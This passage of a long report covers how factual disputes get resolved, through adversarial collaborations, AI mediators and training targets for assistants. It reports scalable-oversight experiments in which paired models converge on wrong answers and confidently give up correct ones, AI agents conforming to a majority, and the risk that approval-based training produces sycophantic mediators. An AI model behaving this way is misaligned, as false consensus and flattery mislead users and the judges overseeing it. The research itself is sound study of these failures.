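They then corrected the accounts of what each study had found. Kahneman accepted that the 2010 paper had applied the plateau to too many people. Killingsworth accepted that his straight line partly resulted from happiness levelling off among the least happy and accelerating among the happiest. An assistant could have suggested these corrections but couldn't have accepted them for the authors. The agreement was incomplete because Deaton didn't take part, and the joint paper warns readers not to assume he endorses its conclusions.

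### Do happier people reach a plateau too?

Later researchers questioned the $100,000 threshold. Bennedsen (2024), in another paper called *Income and emotional well-being*, used the same data but chose the threshold that gave the best statistical fit. That threshold was around $200,000, and above it happiness was flat at every percentile studied. By that account, happier people also reach a plateau, but at a higher income. However, only about 9 per cent of the sample reported incomes of $250,000 or more, and Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions.

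Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, traced this result to a detail of the model. Bennedsen had fitted separate lines below and above the threshold, as the 2023 paper had done. The lines don't have to meet, so the model can imply that happiness suddenly jumps when someone's income passes $200,000. Derlin and colleagues made them meet by using

w = a + b ln y, for y ≤ τ

w = a + b ln y + c(ln y − ln τ), for y > τ,

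where w is happiness, y is income and τ is the threshold. At y = τ the extra term is zero, so the slope can change there but happiness can't jump. Above the threshold the slope is b + c.

With the threshold τ set at $200,000, the slope was 0.116 for incomes below it and 0.090 for incomes above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the 15th percentile levelled off, much as in the 2023 paper. When Derlin and colleagues instead chose the threshold that best fit the data, it moved to about $500,000. Only 1.2 per cent of the sample, about 400 people, earned more than that.

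The plateau among the least happy people therefore still appears when the model changes, but the data are inconclusive about whether happier people eventually reach one. An assistant could tell people on both sides that whether there is a plateau appears to depend on how happy people are, but it shouldn't describe $100,000 as a known turning point. All these analyses use the same sample of employed Americans, so they don't cover retired people or other countries.

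### When the condition fails or nobody finds one

Kahneman's other collaborations had less clear results. He had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. For example, an investor who sells the better stock feels worse than one who never bought it. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they hadn't done. Kahneman proposed that this regret was wistful and almost pleasant, rather than the kind that makes people angry at themselves. Their joint experiment showed that regret after a long delay is mostly wistful but can also be intense, so his proposed condition only partly held.

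Another pair of collaborators found conditions but still disagreed afterward. Gary Klein is known for admiring expert intuition, and Kahneman for studying its failures. After six or seven years of work, they published three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Yet according to Kahneman, Klein remained an admirer of intuition while Kahneman himself remained a critic. They could accept the same conditions and still differ about whether intuition's successes or its failures were more interesting.

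A large collaboration on consciousness, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), found no condition that reconciled the two theories it tested. Leading proponents of both were among the co-authors. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. It predicts that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responds strongly when an image disappears. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how closely a system's parts work together. It predicts that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised for as long as a person sees the image.

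*Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the results from 256 participants. The prefrontal areas responded when an image appeared but not when it disappeared, although other areas responded to both. The sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain did not appear either. Both sides had agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed.

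Both theories' predictions concerned the same participants looking at the same images, so the two camps couldn't attribute the failures to different circumstances. The consortium declined to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory think the results confirmed two of their three predictions, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation. Kahneman had predicted that researchers in this kind of project would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. The dispute continues, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

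### How adversarial collaborations usually end

Settling a long dispute this way takes a lot of work. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a decade-long debate. *Notes From an Extended Adversarial Collaboration* describes a bigger attempt, in which three laboratories in different countries, with different theories of how people hold information in mind, worked together for several years and ran each study in two of them at once.

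For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, took part in a survey or interview. About 34 per cent said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. No one said the results favoured the other side. Five said their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough, given the evidence.

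Some of the complicated answers describe scope conditions. One scholar said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. One of the neutral arbiters who oversee such projects said both sides had turned out to be "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". Another participant found that the conflict had come partly from a decision about how to analyse the data. An assistant that looked only for differences in population or setting could miss this cause.

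These answers don't show how often scientific disputes have a hidden condition. People who think both sides may be partly right are probably more willing to join such a project, and participants may prefer a result that lets everyone keep part of their theory. Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had started a collaboration but not finished it, so they may have missed the disputes that were hardest to reconcile.

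## AI systems as mediators of factual disputes

An adversarial collaboration usually needs someone to record what each side claims, find where the claims clash and hold everyone to the agreed test. Language models can do some of this work. But most studies of AI mediation don't address factual disputes, and the mediator can succeed without anyone learning who was right. In some, a model writes a statement that a whole group can accept. In others, it calms people down or suggests trades, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review.

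### A dispute about minority faces

Language models helped two camps of psychologists set up an adversarial collaboration, published in June 2026 as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The dispute began with *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022), which argues that members of minority groups stand out because they are uncommon, so people overestimate how many are present.

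Both camps accepted that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones. They disagreed about whether people overestimate a rare group even more when it is also a minority in their society. In the key experiment, White Americans looked at displays of Black and White faces. They overestimated whichever group was rarer, but by more when that group was Black.

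The displays had a white background, and darker faces stand out more against white. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 199 people, using both white and black backgrounds, and found that changing the background could reverse the difference. Another 195 people saw light and dark grey discs instead of faces, and their estimates followed a similar pattern.

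For the collaboration, language models extracted and organised each camp's propositions, and the team used the results to identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted designs for experiments. The researchers refined these and preregistered two experiments, which varied both which group was rare in the display and which was a minority in the participants' community.

A simple model shows why varying both helps. Let o(f, c) be the number of percentage points by which people overestimate group f when f is rare in the display and group c is the minority in their community. Suppose

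o(f, c) = v_f + s if f = c, and v_f otherwise,

where v_f depends on how visible f's faces are and s is the extra overestimation that the critics doubted. If everyone lives where A is the minority, the only available comparison is

o(A, A) − o(B, A) = v_A − v_B + s,

which can be positive because of s or because A's faces are easier to see. Adding the same comparison from a community where B is the minority gives

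(v_A − v_B + s) + (v_B − v_A + s) = 2s,

and the difference in visibility cancels out. If v_A is 8, v_B is 5 and s is 2, the two comparisons are 5 and −1, which add up to 4. If s is 0, they are 3 and −3.

Participants overestimated rare faces more when those faces also belonged to a minority in their community. This supports the original claim, but it doesn't refute the critics' point that the 2022 experiment couldn't separate the effect of community from that of visibility. It also doesn't show that people need to know which groups are minorities, because they may just notice kinds of faces they seldom see. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) offers a similar explanation, that people attend to rare things, remember them and give them too much weight.

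The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. All four critics signed the paper, although its data support the claim they had attacked. This outcome is better than most, because none of the participants Isch and colleagues heard from said the results of their own collaboration had favoured the other side.

How much the AI contributed is unclear. Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare the AI-assisted collaboration with a traditional one or any other way of resolving disputes. The collaboration also had experienced human help. Barbara Mellers had facilitated the work by Kahneman and Killingsworth on income and happiness, and two other co-authors, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, study adversarial collaborations. Varying both factors is a standard way to separate their effects, so the researchers might well have chosen this design without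 the AI.

The collaboration also left out another group of critics, Guay, Marghetis, Wong and Landy, so the agreement in the June paper doesn't extend to them. They argue that people who are unsure of a group's size shift their survey answers towards the size they would expect a group to have. For example, someone who perceives 10 per cent but expects about 30 might answer 20. Kardosh and Sklar reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because people also overestimate minorities when they look at a scene.

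### Can an assistant be an impartial observer?

Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can make a collaboration seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. But an assistant that drafts the list of disagreements and the first designs can influence what the two camps test. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured a similar influence on 50 practitioners of causal inference. Each made four analytical decisions while analysing a dataset with an AI agent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for it.

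Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in their explanations, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The participants worked alone, whereas opponents in a collaboration have a reason to object to a design that favours the other side, though less reason to object to a bias that both sides miss. One precaution would be to have several models draft the list separately and let each camp correct its own entries before either sees a proposed experiment.

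*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system that replaces the disputants as well. Language-model agents represent the rival theories, and the system writes programs that turn the theories into testable models and selects experiments by how informative they are expected to be. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one predicts a result with 90 per cent probability and the other with 10 per cent. The outcome would remove about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which theory is right, but it would remove none if both theories gave the result the same probability.

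The researchers tested this system in a simulation with three classic theories of how people categorize things. A simulation can show whether the search for experiments works, but not whether the theories' human defenders would accept the models as faithful versions of their views.

### Statements that a group can accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which reports experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups discussed topics such as immigration, the minimum wage and climate change. Each participant wrote an opinion, and the model used these to draft several possible group statements. Participants ranked and criticised the statements, the model revised them, and participants ranked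 the new versions to choose a winner. The researchers had trained the model on earlier rounds of human ratings to write statements that the group would approve of.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage given that 50 per cent would mean no preference. Participants found the AI statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Groups were also less divided after using the AI mediator. The researchers later repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the country's demographics.

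None of these measures shows whether a statement is true. Suppose half of a group thinks a higher minimum wage reduces employment and the other half disagrees. Everyone might approve of "the minimum wage should rise at a pace that protects employment". People who expect job losses can read this as a call for a very slow rise, and the others as a call for a fast one. The group then has a shared position, but its members still disagree about how a given rise would affect employment.

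The Habermas Machine's rounds of criticism would still be useful in a factual dispute, because they let people object when the model has misstated their view. In a dispute over the minimum wage, the model could draft "a rise of 5 per cent eliminates few jobs, but a rise of 50 per cent eliminates many", and each side could say whether that is what they meant. Someone would then have to check both claims against the evidence, which the Habermas Machine isn't designed to do.

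Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SoCRATES* that the model in this kind of study never has to decide when to step into a live argument, because it receives people's complete contributions before proposing a solution. They add that recruiting thousands of people is too expensive to repeat for every new model.

### Emotions and trades

Later researchers have had the mediator join the conversation. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play an online seller whose customer wants a refund for a basketball jersey. The customer says the seller sent the wrong one, and the seller says the customer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o always played the customer. Another participant mediated some disputes, a pair of OpenAI models mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.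 In the AI-mediated disputes, GPT-5 mini rated whether to intervene after every message, and GPT-5 wrote an intervention when the score was above 7 out of 10.

The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators, who were novices. It also suggested significantly more trades. It may have helped people reach better joint outcomes when their priorities left more room for a trade, but the evidence was only marginally significant. Since every buyer was an AI, the study doesn't show how two angry people would respond to the mediator.

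The trades worked because the two sides valued different things. Each side divided 100 points among the issues. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to having the buyer's review removed and 16 to keeping their own. The buyer gave 57 to a refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed and 14 to keeping its own. If the seller gives no refund and both reviews stay up, the seller gets 55 points and the buyer 14. A full refund with both reviews removed gives the seller 30 and the buyer 73, so the total rises from 69 to 103. (Both totals leave out apologies.)

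Whether the listing described the jersey correctly is a factual question that anyone with a copy of the listing could check. But the parties negotiate only over the refund, the reviews and the apologies, and the score depends only on those, so the best deal is the same whether the buyer or the seller is right about the listing. If an assistant proposed this kind of compromise in a dispute over whether a drug works, such as agreeing that it works half as well as its supporters say, the compromise would probably neither fit the evidence nor help the patient.

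Calming people down doesn't resolve their disagreement. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected hostile arguments from Reddit, added messages from an AI mediator and had another model simulate the users' replies. The simulated users became less toxic but stayed about as argumentative as before. That may be what a mediator should aim for in a factual dispute, because people who have stopped insulting each other can still argue about the evidence.

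Hale and Gratch also told their mediators to step in when the parties misunderstood each other. The same instruction applies directly to disputes like the one between Ana and Ben, who had different time spans in mind.

### When to intervene

*SoCRATES* tests mediators on 40 simulated conflicts, five from each of eight fields, including healthcare, business and international relations. A language model found real disputes on the web, and GPT-5.4 rewrote them as scenarios with a list of topics, a set of options for each topic and private priorities for each party. Yun and colleagues kept a scenario only if it ended in deadlock all three times AI agents played it without a mediator. The mediator sees the background and the conversation but has to infer the parties' private priorities, much as an assistant has to infer unstated assumptions.

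A judge model scores how far the parties agree on each topic, and the average, S, runs from 0 to 1. The main result is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

consensus gain = 100 × (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without).

Consensus gain is the percentage of the initial disagreement that a mediator removes. If agreement is 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or about 33. The best of eight models averaged roughly that. The judge's scores correlated at 0.82 with those of two experts, so they seem to measure agreement well. But a mediator that persuaded everyone to accept a false claim about a vaccine would have a consensus gain of 100. The scenarios can't test for this kind of error, because each topic is a choice between options that the parties value differently, with no correct answer.

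The gains varied a lot with social conditions, such as how emotional the parties were, how much history they shared and whether a third party joined in. These conditions also matter in factual disputes, because people have to keep talking long enough to explain what they meant. However, a mediator that does well here by persuading people to compromise might still be bad at noticing that they are talking about different populations.

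*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested timing separately, using 1,661 dialogues that were also simulated. Two AI characters from different countries chat about something neutral until an instruction makes them clash over a cultural value, such as what makes a good neighbour. Six models had to choose the turn at which a mediator should step in. Their accuracy ranged from 11.3 to 35.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for random guessing among the six possible turns. Asking them to reason step by step made them less accurate. The models favoured certain positions in the conversation, whatever the characters were saying.

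Training on the dialogues raised timing accuracy above 91 per cent for all three open models, but only the two larger ones made significant gains in what they said as mediators. Timing may have been easy to learn because the instruction to clash starts the conflict abruptly. In a real conversation, people may use a word in different senses from the start and can talk past each other for several minutes before either objects. The untrained models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better without training.

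Lee and colleagues count a mediation as successful if it moves a speaker along a six-stage scale of attitudes to other cultures. The lower stages include denying that cultures differ and treating differences as a threat. At the fourth stage, the speaker accepts other cultures' views as equally valid alternatives. This is a reasonable goal when two people disagree about what makes a good neighbour. But a runner who thinks that years of training raise resting blood pressure should not come to see his view and his doctor's as equally valid. A model that learned to aim for this outcome in every argument would settle some disputes by treating factual errors as valid views.

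### The Double Crux Bot

The Double Crux Bot, a small system that came out of a 2023 residency programme, is the one designed most directly for factual disagreements. It guided two people through a double crux conversation on Slack or Discord, using a GPT model to ask each of them for their reasons and look for a crux. It didn't propose a solution or let the users negotiate one.

In the bot developers' example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organisation should have a code of conduct. One thinks a badly enforced code does harm, and the other thinks even an unenforced code improves the culture. The bot might find that their crux is whether a code needs enforcement to work. "With enforcement" looks like a scope condition, and both colleagues may accept that a well-enforced code would help. They could then agree to adopt and enforce a code, but they would still disagree about unenforced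 codes, and an assistant that told them they had both been right would be wrong about those.

The developers warned that the bot was less useful for conflicts of interest and questions of personal ethics. One reader objected that the code-of-conduct example seemed to be such a case. The developers replied that the colleagues both wanted a better workplace and differed only about how to get one. A conversation that starts with a factual question can easily turn out to be about values, so a facilitator has to keep checking which kind of disagreement it is.

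The developers released the bot to gather feedback and published no measurements of how often it found a crux or whether users changed their minds. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025 and left the code public.

### Two models look for a crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, applied the idea of a crux to conversations between models. They studied how a weaker judge, human or AI, can supervise stronger systems. They gave pairs of models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right.

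In each round, each model reads the other's argument and names a crux, which can be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question. Each model then keeps its answer or switches to the other's, and writes a new argument either way. The models stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the conversation and chooses the final answer. The protocol is looser than double crux because it doesn't require that settling the crux would change either model's answer.

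Jiang and colleagues compared this with a debate, in which neither model may change its answer, and with independent advice, in which the models never see each other's arguments. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

| Pair of models | Better model alone | Independent advice | Debate | Looking for a crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
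| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The "better model alone" column shows how often the better model's first answer was right. Looking for a crux beat debate by about 13 percentage points on average, but debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two answers at random would score 50 per cent. Always taking the first answer of the generally better model would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than looking for a crux. Only GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did better by talking than the better model did alone.

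On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges chose correctly about 38 per cent of the time after GPT-4o and Claude talked to each other to search for a crux, compared with 57 per cent after the two models gave independent advice. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

The experiment also leaves out apparent conflicts, in which both answers are right under different conditions. Every question has one correct answer, and each model can only keep its own answer or adopt the other's. To test whether models can recognize apparent conflicts, researchers would need to mix in questions where a hidden condition reconciles the two answers and see whether the models propose a condition only for those questions.

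### Agreement on a wrong answer

The models nearly always agreed in the end, whether or not the answer was right. Both pairs reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases on every set of questions. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the two models:

accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

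where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. The last term is tiny here. From the judge's scores, more than a third of the agreements must have been on the wrong answer, an outcome that Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

The models' confidence ratings did little to indicate when their answers were wrong. They rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which the researchers converted to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A model that always rated its confidence "high" when it was wrong would have an average squared error of 0.75², or about 0.56. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.55 when it gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so it was nearly always highly confident in its mistake. Claude gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones.

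Larger groups of models can have the same problem. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that did well on a simple visual test when working alone confidently gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority. Adding more models to a discussion therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

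None of these models received a reward for agreeing. Training a mediator to maximise approval or consensus would further encourage it to tell people that they are both right, since this answer is easy to give and often pleases everyone. The risk is greatest when the parties can't check the answer themselves.

Designers have tried several ways to limit errors that models share. The protocol from Jiang and colleagues lets two models finish without agreeing and give the judge the crux of their disagreement, but the models did this in only 12 cases. The researchers also varied how sycophantic and persuasive the models were, with little improvement, and they call for safeguards against shared errors.

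Another approach is to protect dissent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, describes a system in which group members privately tell an AI their minority view, and the AI presents it to the others as its own. This may help someone who is afraid to speak up, though a minority view can also be wrong. The review cites another study in which an AI devil's advocate challenged the majority's opinion but had little effect on how appropriately the group used AI advice. When a model objects because it was told to, its objection is little guide to the evidence, and people may discount it for that reason.

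Designers can also have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a dispute and let someone else decide. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with people who held strong prior beliefs as judges. The debates helped these judges, but in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, debate did no better than chance. The two studies used very different judges and questions, so it isn't clear when debate works. Debate also rests on the assumption that one side is wrong, so it is a poor way to discover that both claims hold under different conditions.

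The collaboration on minority faces had the strongest protection against agreement for bad reasons, because the two camps settled on their experiments before they had the results, and the data then favoured one claim. Their confidence could still have converged for a bad reason, such as a wish to end the quarrel, but readers can check the agreement against the data. A mediator in an everyday dispute can rarely run an experiment, but before it looks anything up, it can ask both people what they expect the evidence to show and which finding would change their minds. If the evidence then supports one of them, the mediator should say so, even if the other refuses to agree.

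## Training the assistant: target answers, data and rewards

To train an assistant for factual disputes, developers have to decide which replies to reward. The right reply may be a verdict, a list of views, a conditional answer or a clarifying question, depending on the dispute.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose a man tells an assistant that exercise lowers blood pressure, adds that his sister thinks it raises it, and asks who is right. The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

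| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | You are. Regular training lowers blood pressure by about 6 mmHg. |
| List of views | Some studies find that exercise raises blood pressure and others find that it lowers it. |
| Conditional answer | You may both be right. Blood pressure rises during a workout, but after months of training it is usually lower at rest, by about 6 mmHg on average. |
| Clarifying question | Do you mean readings during exercise or at rest? |

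The conditional answer is best here because good evidence supports both claims and two sentences can cover them. The verdict rejects something true that the sister may have meant. But if she had said that years of running raise resting blood pressure, she and her brother would disagree about the same readings, and the assistant should tell them that the evidence favours him.

A list of views is the right answer when the evidence doesn't favour any one view, or when the dispute is about values. For example, studies conflict on whether training lowers peak blood pressure during exercise. A good list would give each group's results and, to avoid hedging, explain that the studies don't show which difference between the groups matters.

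The assistant should ask a question when its reply depends on something that only the person knows. If the man's doctor has told him to avoid sudden rises in blood pressure, heavy lifting could be dangerous for him whatever it does to his resting pressure. But if he only wants to settle an argument with his sister, a question delays an answer the assistant could have given at once.

### What developers' policies ask for

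OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises its document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, an assistant with weak evidence shouldn't be confident that one side is right, or that both are.

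*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to cover the possible meanings if it can, and to seek clarification as needed. This favours a conditional answer when one is short enough, and a question otherwise. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The warning is about people's wishes, but it also applies to their claims, because an assistant that silently chooses the most charitable reading of two opposed statements has decided for the speakers what they meant.

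An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, gave clarifying questions little weight. Its headings, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This was a guideline, the weakest kind of default, which the context of a conversation can override, so a user who wrote "just tell me who's right" would probably have overridden it. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when someone asks how quickly the rises from each run add up, because the assistant should reply that they don't add up on average.

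*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude. As the legal publication Lawfare points out, the document prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so Claude should present balanced perspectives rather than advocate one. This suits disputes over values, but some politically contested questions are also factual, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. An assistant could state what the evidence shows about small and large rises without saying whether the benefits outweigh any lost jobs. If a developer's training rewards balance on the factual part too, the assistant may learn to balance views that the evidence doesn't support equally.

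General principles like these don't teach a model which reply a particular dispute needs, so the examples matter a great deal. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. Training examples about disputes could easily have the same fault. The claims that blood pressure rises during a run and falls with training are easy to reconcile, and a flat-earth dispute is easy to settle. A model could get both right without learning how to judge two conflicting drug trials.

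Models also don't always follow their developers' policies. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the later GPT-5 models' overall compliance with the Model Spec was in the mid-to-high 80s.

### Matching the reply to the conflict

In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues defined an expected reply for each of five types of conflict between search results. They collected 458 questions, ran most of them through Google Search, and had two annotators with linguistic expertise label the type of conflict. The annotators discussed any disagreements, and a third person reviewed the result.

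| Type | Expected reply | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubts | 161 |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Prefer the recent sources | 62 |
| Misinformation | Disregard the inaccurate source | 5 |

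Sources provide "complementary information", which is close to an apparent conflict, when one person could reasonably agree with all of them. For example, if the question is whether public transport is faster than driving in cities, the expected reply would explain that it depends on the city.

One failed answer in the misinformation category is a small example of false reconciliation. The question was when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The season premiered on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May, but one source gave 30 May as the release date. The model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released on May 30", treating the source's mistake as a second event.

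Two groups of researchers disagree about how an assistant should answer when studies conflict. Cattan and colleagues treat questions such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo like the question of whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, and expect a neutral summary for both. In the biomedical benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, an answer that declines to choose between conflicting findings fails. Training an assistant on both standards would reward and punish the same reply. The assistant should summarise the debate neutrally if the evidence is balanced, and otherwise say which side has more support, so the training examples need to record how strong the evidence is on each side.

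Some conflicts in this category may also have hidden conditions. In one example, a source reports that fasting reduced diabetics' need for insulin in a few small studies, while another advises people with diabetes not to fast. Both could be right, since fasting could have this benefit and still be too risky without a doctor's supervision. A neutral summary of the two sides might not mention that supervision matters.

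Cattan and colleagues tested six model set-ups with several prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply was of the expected kind, and it agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. The table gives the share of replies of the expected kind from the best set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on.

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt gives the correct type |
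|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model usually failed on conflicting opinions by giving only one side or leaning heavily towards it. When there was no conflict, its failures were often hedges. Naming the type first doubled its success on conflicting opinions, but slightly lowered it where the sources agreed.

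Across the six set-ups, telling the model the correct type raised the share of suitable replies by 24 percentage points on average, while having the model name the type itself raised it by 9. The models could evidently write the right kind of reply but had trouble telling which kind was needed. The best model named the correct type for only 65.3 per cent of questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, though they also have trouble telling apparent conflicts from substantive ones in biomedicine. A developer should therefore probably reward naming the correct type as well as giving a suitable reply.

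A general instruction to be balanced can't replace diagnosing the disagreement. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt to "be cautious and hedge accordingly", which suits an open debate. It also includes a prompt that accepts only the answer A or B, which suits a question with one correct answer. When a user asks an ordinary question, the assistant has to work out which approach to take.

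Developers could also reward answers using ConfRAG, the benchmark of contradictory web pages, which measures how well an answer covers the reasons behind each view. This would discourage answers that only list the views. But if coverage were the only reward, an assistant could raise its score by repeating every reason on the pages, including bad ones.

### Where training examples could come from

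A training example needs two claims and, if a condition reconciles them, that condition and evidence that it is real. Three kinds of source could supply these.

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of claims labelled by a model | There are thousands of them | The assistant learns the labeller's mistakes |
| Moderators tested in meta-analyses | They include conditions that turned out not to matter | The studies are often too small to tell |
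| Disputes tested in joint studies | The disputants say what they meant and agree on a test | There are very few |

Model-labelled pairs are the easiest to obtain, but the labels can favour reconciling the results, as BioDivergence's labelling guidelines do. An assistant trained on such pairs could learn that any stated difference between two studies is enough to explain their conflicting results. The expert-reviewed questions from Zhang and colleagues are better, but they include only 1,681 conflicts.

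Meta-analyses can supply conditions that sound plausible but have little support. A developer could give an assistant the rural and partly rural results from the review of bed nets, and reward it for replying that there is no good evidence that the setting matters. But tests often find no interaction only because the sample was too small, so labeling each condition with a credibility rating, as ICEMAN does, would be better than marking it true or false. Meta-analyses that compare whole trials also risk aggregation bias.

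Labels are much more trustworthy when researchers have tested a condition that one side named in advance, but such cases are rare. *Many Labs 5* is especially useful because it tested conditions that specialists found convincing but that mostly failed to make the original findings replicate. However, ten studies are too few to train an assistant, and a large model may have already memorized their results. Even joint studies can leave the condition uncertain, as the later arguments over the income threshold for happiness show.

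Developers can generate more examples with known answers. In the earlier irrigation model, more water helps where weekly rainfall is below 30 millimetres and harms where it is above. A program could write reports from a valley with 10 millimetres and one with 50, whose results would appear to conflict. It could then write reports from valleys with 10 and 20 millimetres and reverse one result, as if someone had copied it down wrongly. Rainfall differs in both pairs but explains only the first conflict. To get both right, the assistant would have to check whether the effect changes sign between the two valleys, not just whether rainfall differs.

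Such reports would be much tidier than real papers. An assistant trained only on them might fail on real disputes. Claude Opus 5 had similar trouble with the laboratory puzzle once it had to find the constraints in written reports.

### Training runs that cover part of the skill

The closest training runs each cover only part of this task. Hossain and colleagues trained a small model to label conflicts and name the main condition, and Liu and colleagues trained one to write questions that reveal hidden disagreements. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to mediate, and Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write reconciliations. None of these researchers trained a general assistant to decide whether a conflict is only apparent and then choose among the four replies.

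In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Chan and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that reconciled 18 per cent of the sentence pairs when it answered directly. They trained it on the same 275 pairs they had used for testing. For each pair, the model wrote eight explanations without reasoning first, and Gemma-4-31B judged them.

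Let p be the premise, h the hypothesis and e the explanation, as before. The reward depends on how the judge labels e given p, and h given both p and e:

| | p and e contradict h | p and e leave h open | p and e make h likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| e contradicts p | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| e is compatible with p | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p makes e likely | −1 | 0 | 1 |

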